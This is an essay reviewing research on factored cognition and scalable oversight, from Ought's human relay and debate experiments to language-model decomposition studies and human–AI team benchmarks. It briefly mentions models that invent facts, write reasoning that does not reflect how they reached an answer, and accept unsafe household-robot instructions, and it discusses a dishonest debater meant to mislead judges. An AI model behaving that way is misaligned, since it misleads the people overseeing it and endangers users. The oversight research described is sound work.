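In one sense, people working in short sittings can do anything a computer can. Ought notes that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can run any program. One way to see this is to consider a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a current state and a table of rules. At each step it reads one symbol, and the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. One worker can carry out one step, using the table, the current state and a pointer to the current place on the tape.

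Suppose the machine has to find out whether the string 1011 contains an odd number of ones. It starts in the state "even". The first worker reads 1 and changes the state to "odd". The second reads 0 and leaves the state unchanged, the third reads 1 and changes it back to "even", and the fourth reads 1 and changes it to "odd". None of them needs to know what the question was. With a longer table, workers could run a chess program in the same way. They could also run a program that writes a good textbook on general relativity, if such a program is possible.

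This is consistent with the obstruction from f. A program can use only the information it receives, and no one has written down the values of f.

Universality doesn't guarantee that the workers can find the program they need. Yudkowsky's agents could run a program that could invent Hessian-free optimisation if someone gave them one, but writing it might be harder than the original task. Running it would also be slow. A modern computer can do a billion steps in about a second, but they would take 28,500 years if each took 15 minutes. Distillation might produce shortcuts, but it would need examples of the results to learn from.

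Even with the right program, the workers' judgement would no longer shape the outcome. In the transit example, H's choice of discount rate reflects how H weighs the present against the future. But when a worker changes "even" to "odd" because the table requires it, any other worker would do the same, whatever their values. The system's aims then depend on whoever wrote the program. If the workers found the program by searching, the system may have aims that nobody chose.

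The commenter who doubted the ten-minute scientists calls workers in this position "human transistors". Yudkowsky argues that letting them depart from the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the system is using it for good or ill, so they wouldn't know when to step in. There is a separate dispute about whether well-meaning workers who do use their judgement can produce a trustworthy system.

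Experts could write a manual that tells workers how to split each kind of question. The workers would then follow a method that somebody understood and approved. But the experts would have to foresee most of the ways the reasoning could go wrong, and part of the proposal's appeal was that people could notice and correct problems as they arose.

Christiano expected people to avoid this outcome by splitting hard tasks in a way that looked fair, without acting as human transistors. He also thought that workers could inspect a theory they didn't understand for signs that it was doing something harmful, as long as the inspection could be split into small tasks. This inspection therefore also depends on the factored cognition hypothesis.

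### Finding a good split

A problem may have a good split that the workers cannot find. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of posts that make precise the distinction between a good split existing and the workers being able to find it. Harth was working alone, outside Ought.

The formal model starts with a person, h, and a pair

(Sₕ, dₕ)

Sₕ is the set of all statements that h could consider. For each statement s, dₕ(s) is a positive number that measures how hard it is for h to verify s, which may be much harder than understanding it. An explanation of s is a list made up of statements s₁, …, sₙ and the statement that they imply s. For example, an explanation of "the trams are cheaper" could state what the trams cost, what the buses cost, and that these costs make the trams cheaper. Because the list includes the implication, anyone who rejects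 s has to reject something on the list.

Harth uses this model to compare HCH with debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In the idealised version, one debater gives an answer and an explanation. The opponent picks any statement in the explanation, and the debater must either explain it or let the judge try to verify it. The judge checks only the statement where the debate ends. For debate to work, every question needs a correct answer whose explanation can be expanded until it rests only on statements the judge can verify.

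HCH requires more, because its workers don't know the answer in advance and have to find the explanation themselves. For example, there are infinitely many primes because, given any finite list of primes, you can construct one that isn't on it. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, multiplying them and adding 1 gives 31, which is prime. In general the result may not be prime, but its prime factors can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. A debater who knows this proof can offer it immediately, but a worker who doesn't know it may never think to ask about finite lists.

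In one of Harth's exercises, a worker can look at 100 explanations chosen at random, and succeeds only if the statements in one of them have a total difficulty of no more than 100. Suppose that there are 10,000 explanations and only one is easy enough. A single worker then has a 1% chance of finding it. If 500 workers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

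A large tree can make up for poor judgment about where to search. If each worker has two assistants, a tree of 100 levels contains about 10³⁰ people, and 100 rounds of perfect distillation would be enough to imitate it. At that size, even crude searches might succeed. But the number of possible explanations may also be enormous, and each statement in a promising explanation may need its own search.

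Harth leans against the view that HCH would be superintelligent. As people learn more about a subject, they find better concepts and better ways to split its problems, and copies that keep starting over can't easily do this. Each worker in HCH also has to combine the subanswers in their own head, a step that nobody can split. Harth is cautiously optimistic about debate, in which a capable debater can choose how to split the problem and the judge only has to check where that split leads.

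## What happened when people and language models worked in small pieces?

Experiments can partly answer whether workers can find good ways to split a problem. Between 2018 and early 2020, Ought ran experiments that gave people a hard problem and limited how much each person could see. Later researchers mostly used language models, and a program or a model often chose the splits. Those later experiments can test whether small pieces of work add up to a good answer, but testing the human's part in the proposal requires people to choose the splits.

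### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. The first player got the problem, a code editor and a shared document for notes. After ten minutes, a player who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

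One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. It has a convenient split. Let p(n, m) be the number of ways to write n using numbers no larger than m. Either m doesn't appear in the sum, or you can take one m away and count the ways to write what remains:

p(n, m) = p(n, m − 1) + p(n − m, m)

A player who found this rule could write it in the notes, and the next player could program it without understanding why it works. The answer, p(100, 99), is 190,569,291.

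The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem, and they expected the relay to be much slower. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four, working for a total of 48 hours.

That is a poor result, but it doesn't show how inefficient the relay was, because the organisers had no comparison group of people working alone. The 48 hours come to about 72 minutes per problem, and some people working alone would also have failed to finish in that time. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players. Most players tried only a few problems, so they had little chance to improve. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working.

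In one chain, 41 players worked on a puzzle for almost seven hours and made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a fairly large program within ten minutes. A different chain, with 13 attempts, produced an answer that was wrong by one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler doesn't accept.

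One participant later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Reading it took the whole ten-minute sitting, so the participant could add nothing. In the terms used earlier, the catch-up time r had reached the sitting length T. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job that required no knowledge of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

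Players also began to adapt by labeling their notes so that others would know what to skip. Some spent their whole turn tidying the document and writing out the next steps. In one puzzle, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. People chose how to split the work, so the relay tests the human's part, but only in a single chain of workers, where nobody could send out several subquestions and combine the answers.

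### From answering questions to judging answers

Ought then ran experiments with trees of questions, in which participants split a task, delegated the parts and used the results. It changed direction in March 2019. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree, and that there was little reason to rebuild answers from small pieces if experts or trained models could already give good ones. People could instead split up the job of judging answers, which is often easier than producing them. Judging also gives a model a score to train on, whereas human demonstrations don't show which of two imperfect imitations is better.

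The new experiments used a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review, which was never all of it. Two experts who had read the whole review gave competing answers. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The experts could lie about anything except the wording of a quotation and its place in the review.

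The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. The two experts also answered each of these questions, and a different judge then had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. The process could finish only if some judges chose without asking anything.

Over 60 people worked a total of more than 150 hours a week, but Ought reported in October 2019 that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and never produced an answer to the original question. Trees can also grow quickly, since if every judge uses all six questions, there are 216 judges three levels down. Ought's remedy was to have the experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede everything else. This makes the work grow with the depth of the tree rather than the number of branches,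 much as in the idealised debate described earlier.

The judges chose the subquestions in this game, so it came closer than the relay to testing what H has to do. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but they mostly didn't. Many of the strategies participants tried depended on the rules of the game or on how music reviews are written. Both participants and staff found it hard to come up with better ones, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic.

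One suggested strategy was for the judge to ask the experts for a method of choosing between the two answers and follow it. This lets the experts, who know more, decide how to split up the question, but the dishonest expert also gets to propose a method. Another was to have each expert write a complete argument in a standard format, so that the judges only had to check it. Ought didn't think any of the strategies was sufficient alone. In its next experiment, its own staff wrote the arguments and the participants only checked them.

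### Film reviews, one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a text when each of them saw only one step of the argument for it. An expert from Ought's staff read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (the expert was at least 90% sure either way). The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from smaller claims, each supported with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

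Some participants saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely the claim was. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

This rule makes it hard for a false claim to pass, because one bad step is enough to expose it, but it also rejects many true claims. If an argument for a true claim has four sound steps, and each passes 80% of the time independently of the others, all four pass only 41% of the time.

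Ought compared three versions of each argument. In the simplest, participants saw only the claim. In the next, they saw the claim with quotations directly for and against it. The last version added smaller claims between the main claim and the quotations, with 4.2 steps on average. The table gives the results under the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

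| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 65% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 69% |

People who saw only the claims were guessing whether each was true, and they were right about 20 of 51. Participants did better when they had an argument to check, even though none of them read the review. In the longest version, 10 of the 11 claims they accepted were true.

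However, Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. In the longest version, the best setting took almost the lowest estimate that anyone gave for a step and failed the step if that estimate was below 23%. Each argument received about 32 estimates, so a single very sceptical participant could cause it to be rejected. A more ordinary rule, which required the median estimate to be above 75%, gave an accuracy of 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

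The settings mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. Ought had hoped that combining several people's estimates would smooth out occasional mistakes, but they disagreed much more than it had expected.

Some mistakes happened because splitting the text misled people. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but no short quotation could show this. The same problem arose in the book-summarising study, where a passage about a dance looked like a marriage proposal.

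In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Participants didn't notice the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and missing evidence can't be quoted. Ought examined nine false claims that had been wrongly accepted, and overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of those errors.

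True claims failed for a different reason, which was that the evidence for them could be spread across several sentences. A review may spend two paragraphs describing strange scenes that together show the film is avant-garde, without any single sentence saying so. Ought thought larger trees would help with this. But larger trees would also have more steps at which a true claim could fail, so judges would have to become more consistent as the trees grew.

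The experiment gives modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments without seeing the whole. It doesn't show that adding levels helps, because the two versions with arguments differed by only a few claims and some participants in the longer version could read more text. It also doesn't test whether people can find a good split, because Ought's staff chose the claims and arguments after reading the reviews, with instructions to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. A worker in HCH would have to build the argument without knowing the answer.

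### Can small trials test the hypothesis?

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, had acknowledged that its early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research, and he thought larger ones would be necessary. The film-review study was the last experiment with people on Ought's list of results, and the next entries are the language-model tools from 2022. People continued to argue about what the trials meant after they ended.

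Critics thought the results were predictable. One argued that every company already tests whether people can split up intellectual work, at far greater scale than any laboratory, and that most do it badly. The critic thought removing office politics wouldn't solve this, because start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the same thing still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Factored cognition needs a group to succeed when no member does a large part of the work. The critic therefore rejected the comparison with companies, which achieve things no individual could, because a company also puts in far more hours and one member may still do most of the work. An engineer made the same point from experience. He said ten people can design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser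 is a different algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to see it. He thought a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

Defenders of the proposal had also expected the relay to struggle. Before anyone had played, one researcher predicted that a difficult Project Euler puzzle would take over 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take him alone, which meant more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible. He had expected small groups to fail at hard problems, so their failure gave him little reason to change his mind about very large groups.

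He also thought copies of a model have advantages over the volunteers. Once someone has designed an elaborate way of working, every copy can use it, whereas each new person has to learn it. The enormous trees that repeated training could imitate might also use methods that no human organisation could. The critic replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any failing method by saying it would work at a vastly larger scale.

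Small trials can miss failures as well as successes. For example, a worker deep in a tree might ignore the subquestion and send back an urgent, persuasive message that happens to be wrong. This may never happen in a tree of 20 people, but it will happen many times in an enormous one. The messages that reach the top will be the ones workers were most likely to pass on, even if every worker is honest and doing their best.

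By one account, Ought deliberately chose tasks on which success would have been strong evidence for the approach, such as answering hard questions about an unfamiliar text. Failure on such a task is much weaker evidence against it, because more people or better methods might have succeeded. Choosing tasks this way is a reasonable way to look for a breakthrough, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

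The trials are better evidence about the parts of the procedure than about the hypothesis as a whole. They measured how long people take to catch up, how often they agree about a step, and whether they come up with good subquestions without training. The results on all three were worse than the proposal needs. A larger tree doesn't solve these problems, because it has more handovers and more steps to judge. Training and better methods may be the most promising way to solve them, but Ought had only begun to test this.

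### Language models from 2019 to 2023

Ought also tried to train models to split questions. Its 2019 experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model far weaker than current ones. One system split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?", searched Google for each part, and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard collection.

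A second model learned from human examples how to split estimation problems. For the number of cells in a tiny frog, the intended split was

number of cells = volume of the frog / volume of one cell

The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. Like H′ in the 2018 algorithm, the model had to predict how a person would divide a question, and the low score suggests that this was hard for models of the time. But the score may understate how useful the splits were, because a different split can also lead to the right answer. Ought called the two results weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions was promising.

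By 2023, models could write reasonable subquestions after seeing a few examples. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) used this ability to test how answering subquestions in isolation affects a model's reasoning. It compared three methods. In chain of thought, the model wrote out its reasoning in one continuous text before answering. In the isolated version, the model wrote subquestions, separate copies answered them without seeing the original question, and the model then used the subanswers to reach a conclusion. The third method also used subquestions but kept everything in one text.

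Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. To test this, the researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on what it wrote. Chain of thought gave the most accurate answers but was the least faithful. Answering subquestions in isolation gave the most faithful reasoning but lost some of the accuracy, and the third version fell in between.

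A model that can see the whole question may guess the answer early and then write reasons that fit. A copy that sees only "How much salt dissolves in a litre of water?" can't adjust its reply to favour a particular conclusion. This matters for oversight because H learns little from checking subanswers if the final answer doesn't depend on them. But when it does, a wrong subanswer is more likely to produce a wrong conclusion.

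People had a larger role in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), by Reppert and colleagues at Ought. A developer writes a program that splits one type of question into several calls to a model, runs it on examples, and checks the records for the step that fails. The developer then improves that step, perhaps by splitting it further or giving the model more context. The team used the Interactive Composition Explorer, one of the tools from 2022, to display each call.

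"Iterated Decomposition" tested the method on three kinds of questions about research papers, comparing it with programs that split the work less. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging how well trial participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about papers on language processing.

People chose the splits here, and the splits helped. But these people were the system's developers, who could study many failures and revise the program over days or weeks, whereas H has to split an unfamiliar question in one sitting. The developers' method suits a question that comes up thousands of times in slightly different forms. It is closer to the expert-written manual discussed earlier than to a person working out what to ask next.

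### A million moves without a mistake

The largest split so far comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

2ⁿ − 1

moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and 20 disks need 1,048,575. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake about 36% of the time and would almost never finish the one with 20.

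The system gave every move to a separate call. It also asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes, and it threw out replies that showed signs of trouble, such as excessive length. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, then the chance that the right move wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

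If p is 99%, a lead of three votes gets about one move in a million wrong, so the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake is about 34%. With a lead of four, the chance is about 99%. A lead of four takes only a little over four calls per move, because the first four votes usually agree. Voting takes so few calls because the steps are small. If the system voted on complete solutions instead, hardly any of the candidates would be right.

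The system completed all million-odd moves without an error. This is good evidence that reliability doesn't have to collapse as the number of steps grows, which was one of Ought's concerns about large trees. The run is also evidence about shared errors, because if the model had usually chosen the wrong move in even one position, voting would probably have confirmed the mistake.

But the designers chose how to split the task, and the puzzle was easy to split. The moves are clearly separate, the position of the disks contains all the information the next worker needs, and a known rule determines each move. The model calls resemble workers who run a Turing machine one step at a time. A question about a transit system has no such rule, and finding useful steps is most of the difficulty.

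### Models that choose their own splits

In Zhang and colleagues' system, GPT-5 decides how to divide the text among calls to GPT-5-mini, instead of following steps fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues also tested deeper trees, in which a copy that receives a subquestion can write its own program and ask further subquestions.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | Pointer only | One level of subquestions | Two levels | Three levels |
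|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Classifying and counting lines | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| Finding pairs of lines | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |

Extra levels made a clear difference only in the last test, where the system had to list all the pairs of entries that met some condition. The number of pairs grows much faster than the text. A list of n entries contains

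n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, so 1,000 entries make 499,500. The text was short enough for GPT-5 to read in full, yet its score without help was close to zero. A program can go through the pairs systematically once other copies have classified the entries. The average cost with three levels was 39 cents per question, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5 alone. The test had only 20 questions, so the exact gain from each level is uncertain.

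Splitting was less useful when a weaker model chose the splits. When Qwen3-Coder chose them, adding subquestions lowered the score on computer code from 66 to 56 and made almost no difference on the 1,000 documents. Subquestions raised the score for classifying and counting lines from 43.5 to 48, about two more correct answers out of 50. A model may need to be quite capable before it can identify which questions are worth splitting.

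Other methods also did well when the task was to find a few passages. OpenCode, a coding agent that could look through the text in a file, scored 94 on the 1,000 documents, slightly more than any version of Zhang and colleagues' system with GPT-5. It scored only 4.8 on the pairs task.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced part of this work with other models and found that deeper trees made results worse. One level of subquestions raised the score of DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model, from zero to 42.1% on the test of classifying and counting lines. With two levels, the models kept making further calls, returned answers in the wrong format, and invented facts. Splitting also hurt performance on simple tasks and lowered the accuracy of Kimi K2, which already handled long texts well.

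The clearest failure was on a test that asks the model to find one phrase in a long text. Recursion reduced DeepSeek's accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased the time per question from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. At almost six minutes per answer, the assistant is no longer fast in the sense that the original proposal requires. Each condition had a single run of 20 questions, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a nearly hundredfold slowdown.

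These results don't necessarily contradict those for GPT-5, which may be better at stopping at the right point. *Think, But Don't Overthink* recommends better stopping rules. Ought's budgets would limit the number of calls, but a model with a budget still has to decide whether a question needs splitting at all.

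## Have real teams of humans and models outperformed both parts?

When a model both splits a problem and answers the pieces, the result can't show whether a person gains anything by working with it. To test that, researchers have to give similar questions to people alone, the model alone, and the two together. Anthropic published an early test of this kind in 2022, using a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

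### Exam questions and short stories

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge how well they did. The participants are like an overseer who can't be sure that anything the model says is true, but the researchers can still find out who was right. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with known answers instead of experts.

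The exam questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions for school pupils, university students and professionals. The reading questions came from QuALITY, where each question is about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. They could ask the assistant anything, and could reset the conversation so that the assistant no longer had access to its earlier replies.

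| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the best version of the model alone, and much higher than people alone. This complementarity appeared on both sets of questions.

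On the exam questions, some participants invented something close to factored cognition. They asked the model for definitions and individual facts before asking about the whole question, and one wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". They also asked whether each option was true or false, and reset the conversation each time so that one reply couldn't influence the next.

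The study was small, with results from four people on each set and 100 questions per condition. Each group originally had a fifth member. One scored 84% alone on the exam questions, and the other scored 89% alone on the stories. Bowman and colleagues left these two people out because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can provide. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the only people who were clearly stronger than the assistant, and the original proposal starts with a human in that position.

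Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of work beyond human scale never would. This feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. They became more confident with the model's help, and sometimes overconfident. Their combined vote reached the highest level of confidence on 84 exam questions and was right on 81% of them.

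### Answering what you know and copying the rest

A pair can get scores like these without splitting a question or checking an answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, the person scores

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

Suppose the model scores 60%, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, the score is

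0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76%

That is 21 points better than the person and 16 points better than the model, although nobody has examined anything the model said.

The exam results fit this account closely. Someone who scores 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know about 43% of the answers. If they instead copied a model that is right 57.2% of the time on the questions they didn't know, they would score 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match is probably partly luck, because people half-know many answers and models tend to do better on questions that people find easy. But since copying could produce nearly the same score, the exam score alone is not evidence of skilful questioning.

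Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for this strategy in the original transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages to the model before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none and were less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation. The same patterns appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, which would explain at least some of the gain.

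People probably ask more about harder questions, which may explain why longer conversations went with more errors. The pattern therefore doesn't show that asking for separate facts was harmful, but it does remove the main reason for thinking that it helped.

Deferring also stops working as models improve. If a person answers a share k of the questions, and is right on a fraction r of those, while the model is right on a fraction m of every kind of question, the pair's lead over the model is

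k × (r − m)

In the example above, the lead is 0.40 × (1 − 0.60), or 16 points. Now suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time when they feel sure. The lead becomes 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.95), a loss of 2 points. This person would score higher by copying every answer, but would provide no oversight.

The gain on the story questions is harder to explain this way, since nobody knew the stories beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation about a story and the accuracy of the answer. The participants' notes suggest a different reason for the gain. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and looked for it in the story. When the model paraphrased instead, they searched the text for an unusual term it had used, such as "radium gun". Both checks take far less time than reading 5,000 words, so they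 meet the condition that checking a subanswer must take less work than finding it. The checks worked less well on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where the model tended to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text. The evidence is thin, with only four participants, but this part of the study most resembles what the proposal needs.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

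Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments, using two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Few participants could be expected to do much better than chance without help.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants only discussed the questions with it, and they were right 69% of the time. The other half also read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

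In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time, each working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, revised their estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was again 75%.

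Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer, a kind of decomposition in which the model splits up the job of checking its own work. Participants with these questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4 and did no research. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a gain of about eight points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

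After 20 minutes of online research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something, but not enough to reject the errors. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant, who didn't understand a legal question even after researching it, wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

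Becoming more confident in an answer after looking for a mistake and not finding one isn't a bias if the search would probably have found any mistake there was, but here it often wouldn't have. Experts reviewed the questions GPT-4 suggested for the 12 problems it had got wrong, and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

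Participants in this experiment saw the model's conclusion before checking it. In the original proposal, the human asks for the parts first and then draws the conclusion alone. That order might reduce the bias, but neither experiment tested it.

### When the human is the stronger party

The experiments so far compare people with language models, but researchers had been studying teams of people and other kinds of AI for years. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

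To compare scores on very different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means the pair was better by half the usual spread in scores. The result depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
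| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The large gain over people alone is easy to achieve. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person can improve by always following the advice of a more accurate AI, but then it is unclear why the person is needed. Pairs usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The same pattern appears when people decide whether two photographs show the same face. In the earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with an AI's help never became more accurate than the AI.

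Two tasks from one research project show that the relative strength of the two parties matters. People had to recognise fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs. Both tasks used the same type of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

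People gained from working with AI when they were better than it, and the proposal starts with H in that position, since the model is supposed to be slightly weaker. But if the pattern holds, training a stronger model would move the pair into conditions where working together hurts performance.

This pattern may have other causes, because the experiments differed in many ways besides whether the human or the AI was stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, the person received input from an AI and made the final decision. People generally weren't splitting a question into parts and consulting a model about each one. The average loss also came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

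In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the overall picture is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used had conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice and participants saw the right answers, the average g was +0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no right answers, it was −0.31. None of these experiments varied the feedback deliberately, so the difference may have other causes.

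If feedback does help, it is of limited use for oversight, because a person can't learn the right answer to a question that nobody can judge. Overseers could practise on easier questions with known answers, but their sense of when to trust the model would then have to carry over to harder ones.

### Choosing between two independent answers

Researchers can keep people from deferring to the model by collecting the person's and the model's answers separately, then choosing one for each question. This works if the two tend to be wrong on different questions and there is some way to tell which answer to trust.

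Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether combining people with a model could outperform either alone, using more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts, and deciding whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. The model answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people and 43.5% for a single person. The best rule for choosing between the vote and the model reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the model alone from zero.

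The possible gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The rules also couldn't identify those questions, because they relied on the model's confidence, which on the deception tasks was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where people would have more to contribute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of which resemble real oversight work. For example, some asked whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously, and others whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people voted on each question, and the vote was almost as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers fell into four groups:

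| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. A perfect chooser, who always picked a right answer if either of them had given one, would score

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Some of this gain would come from people refusing unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepts. On one group of household robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 such instructions, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

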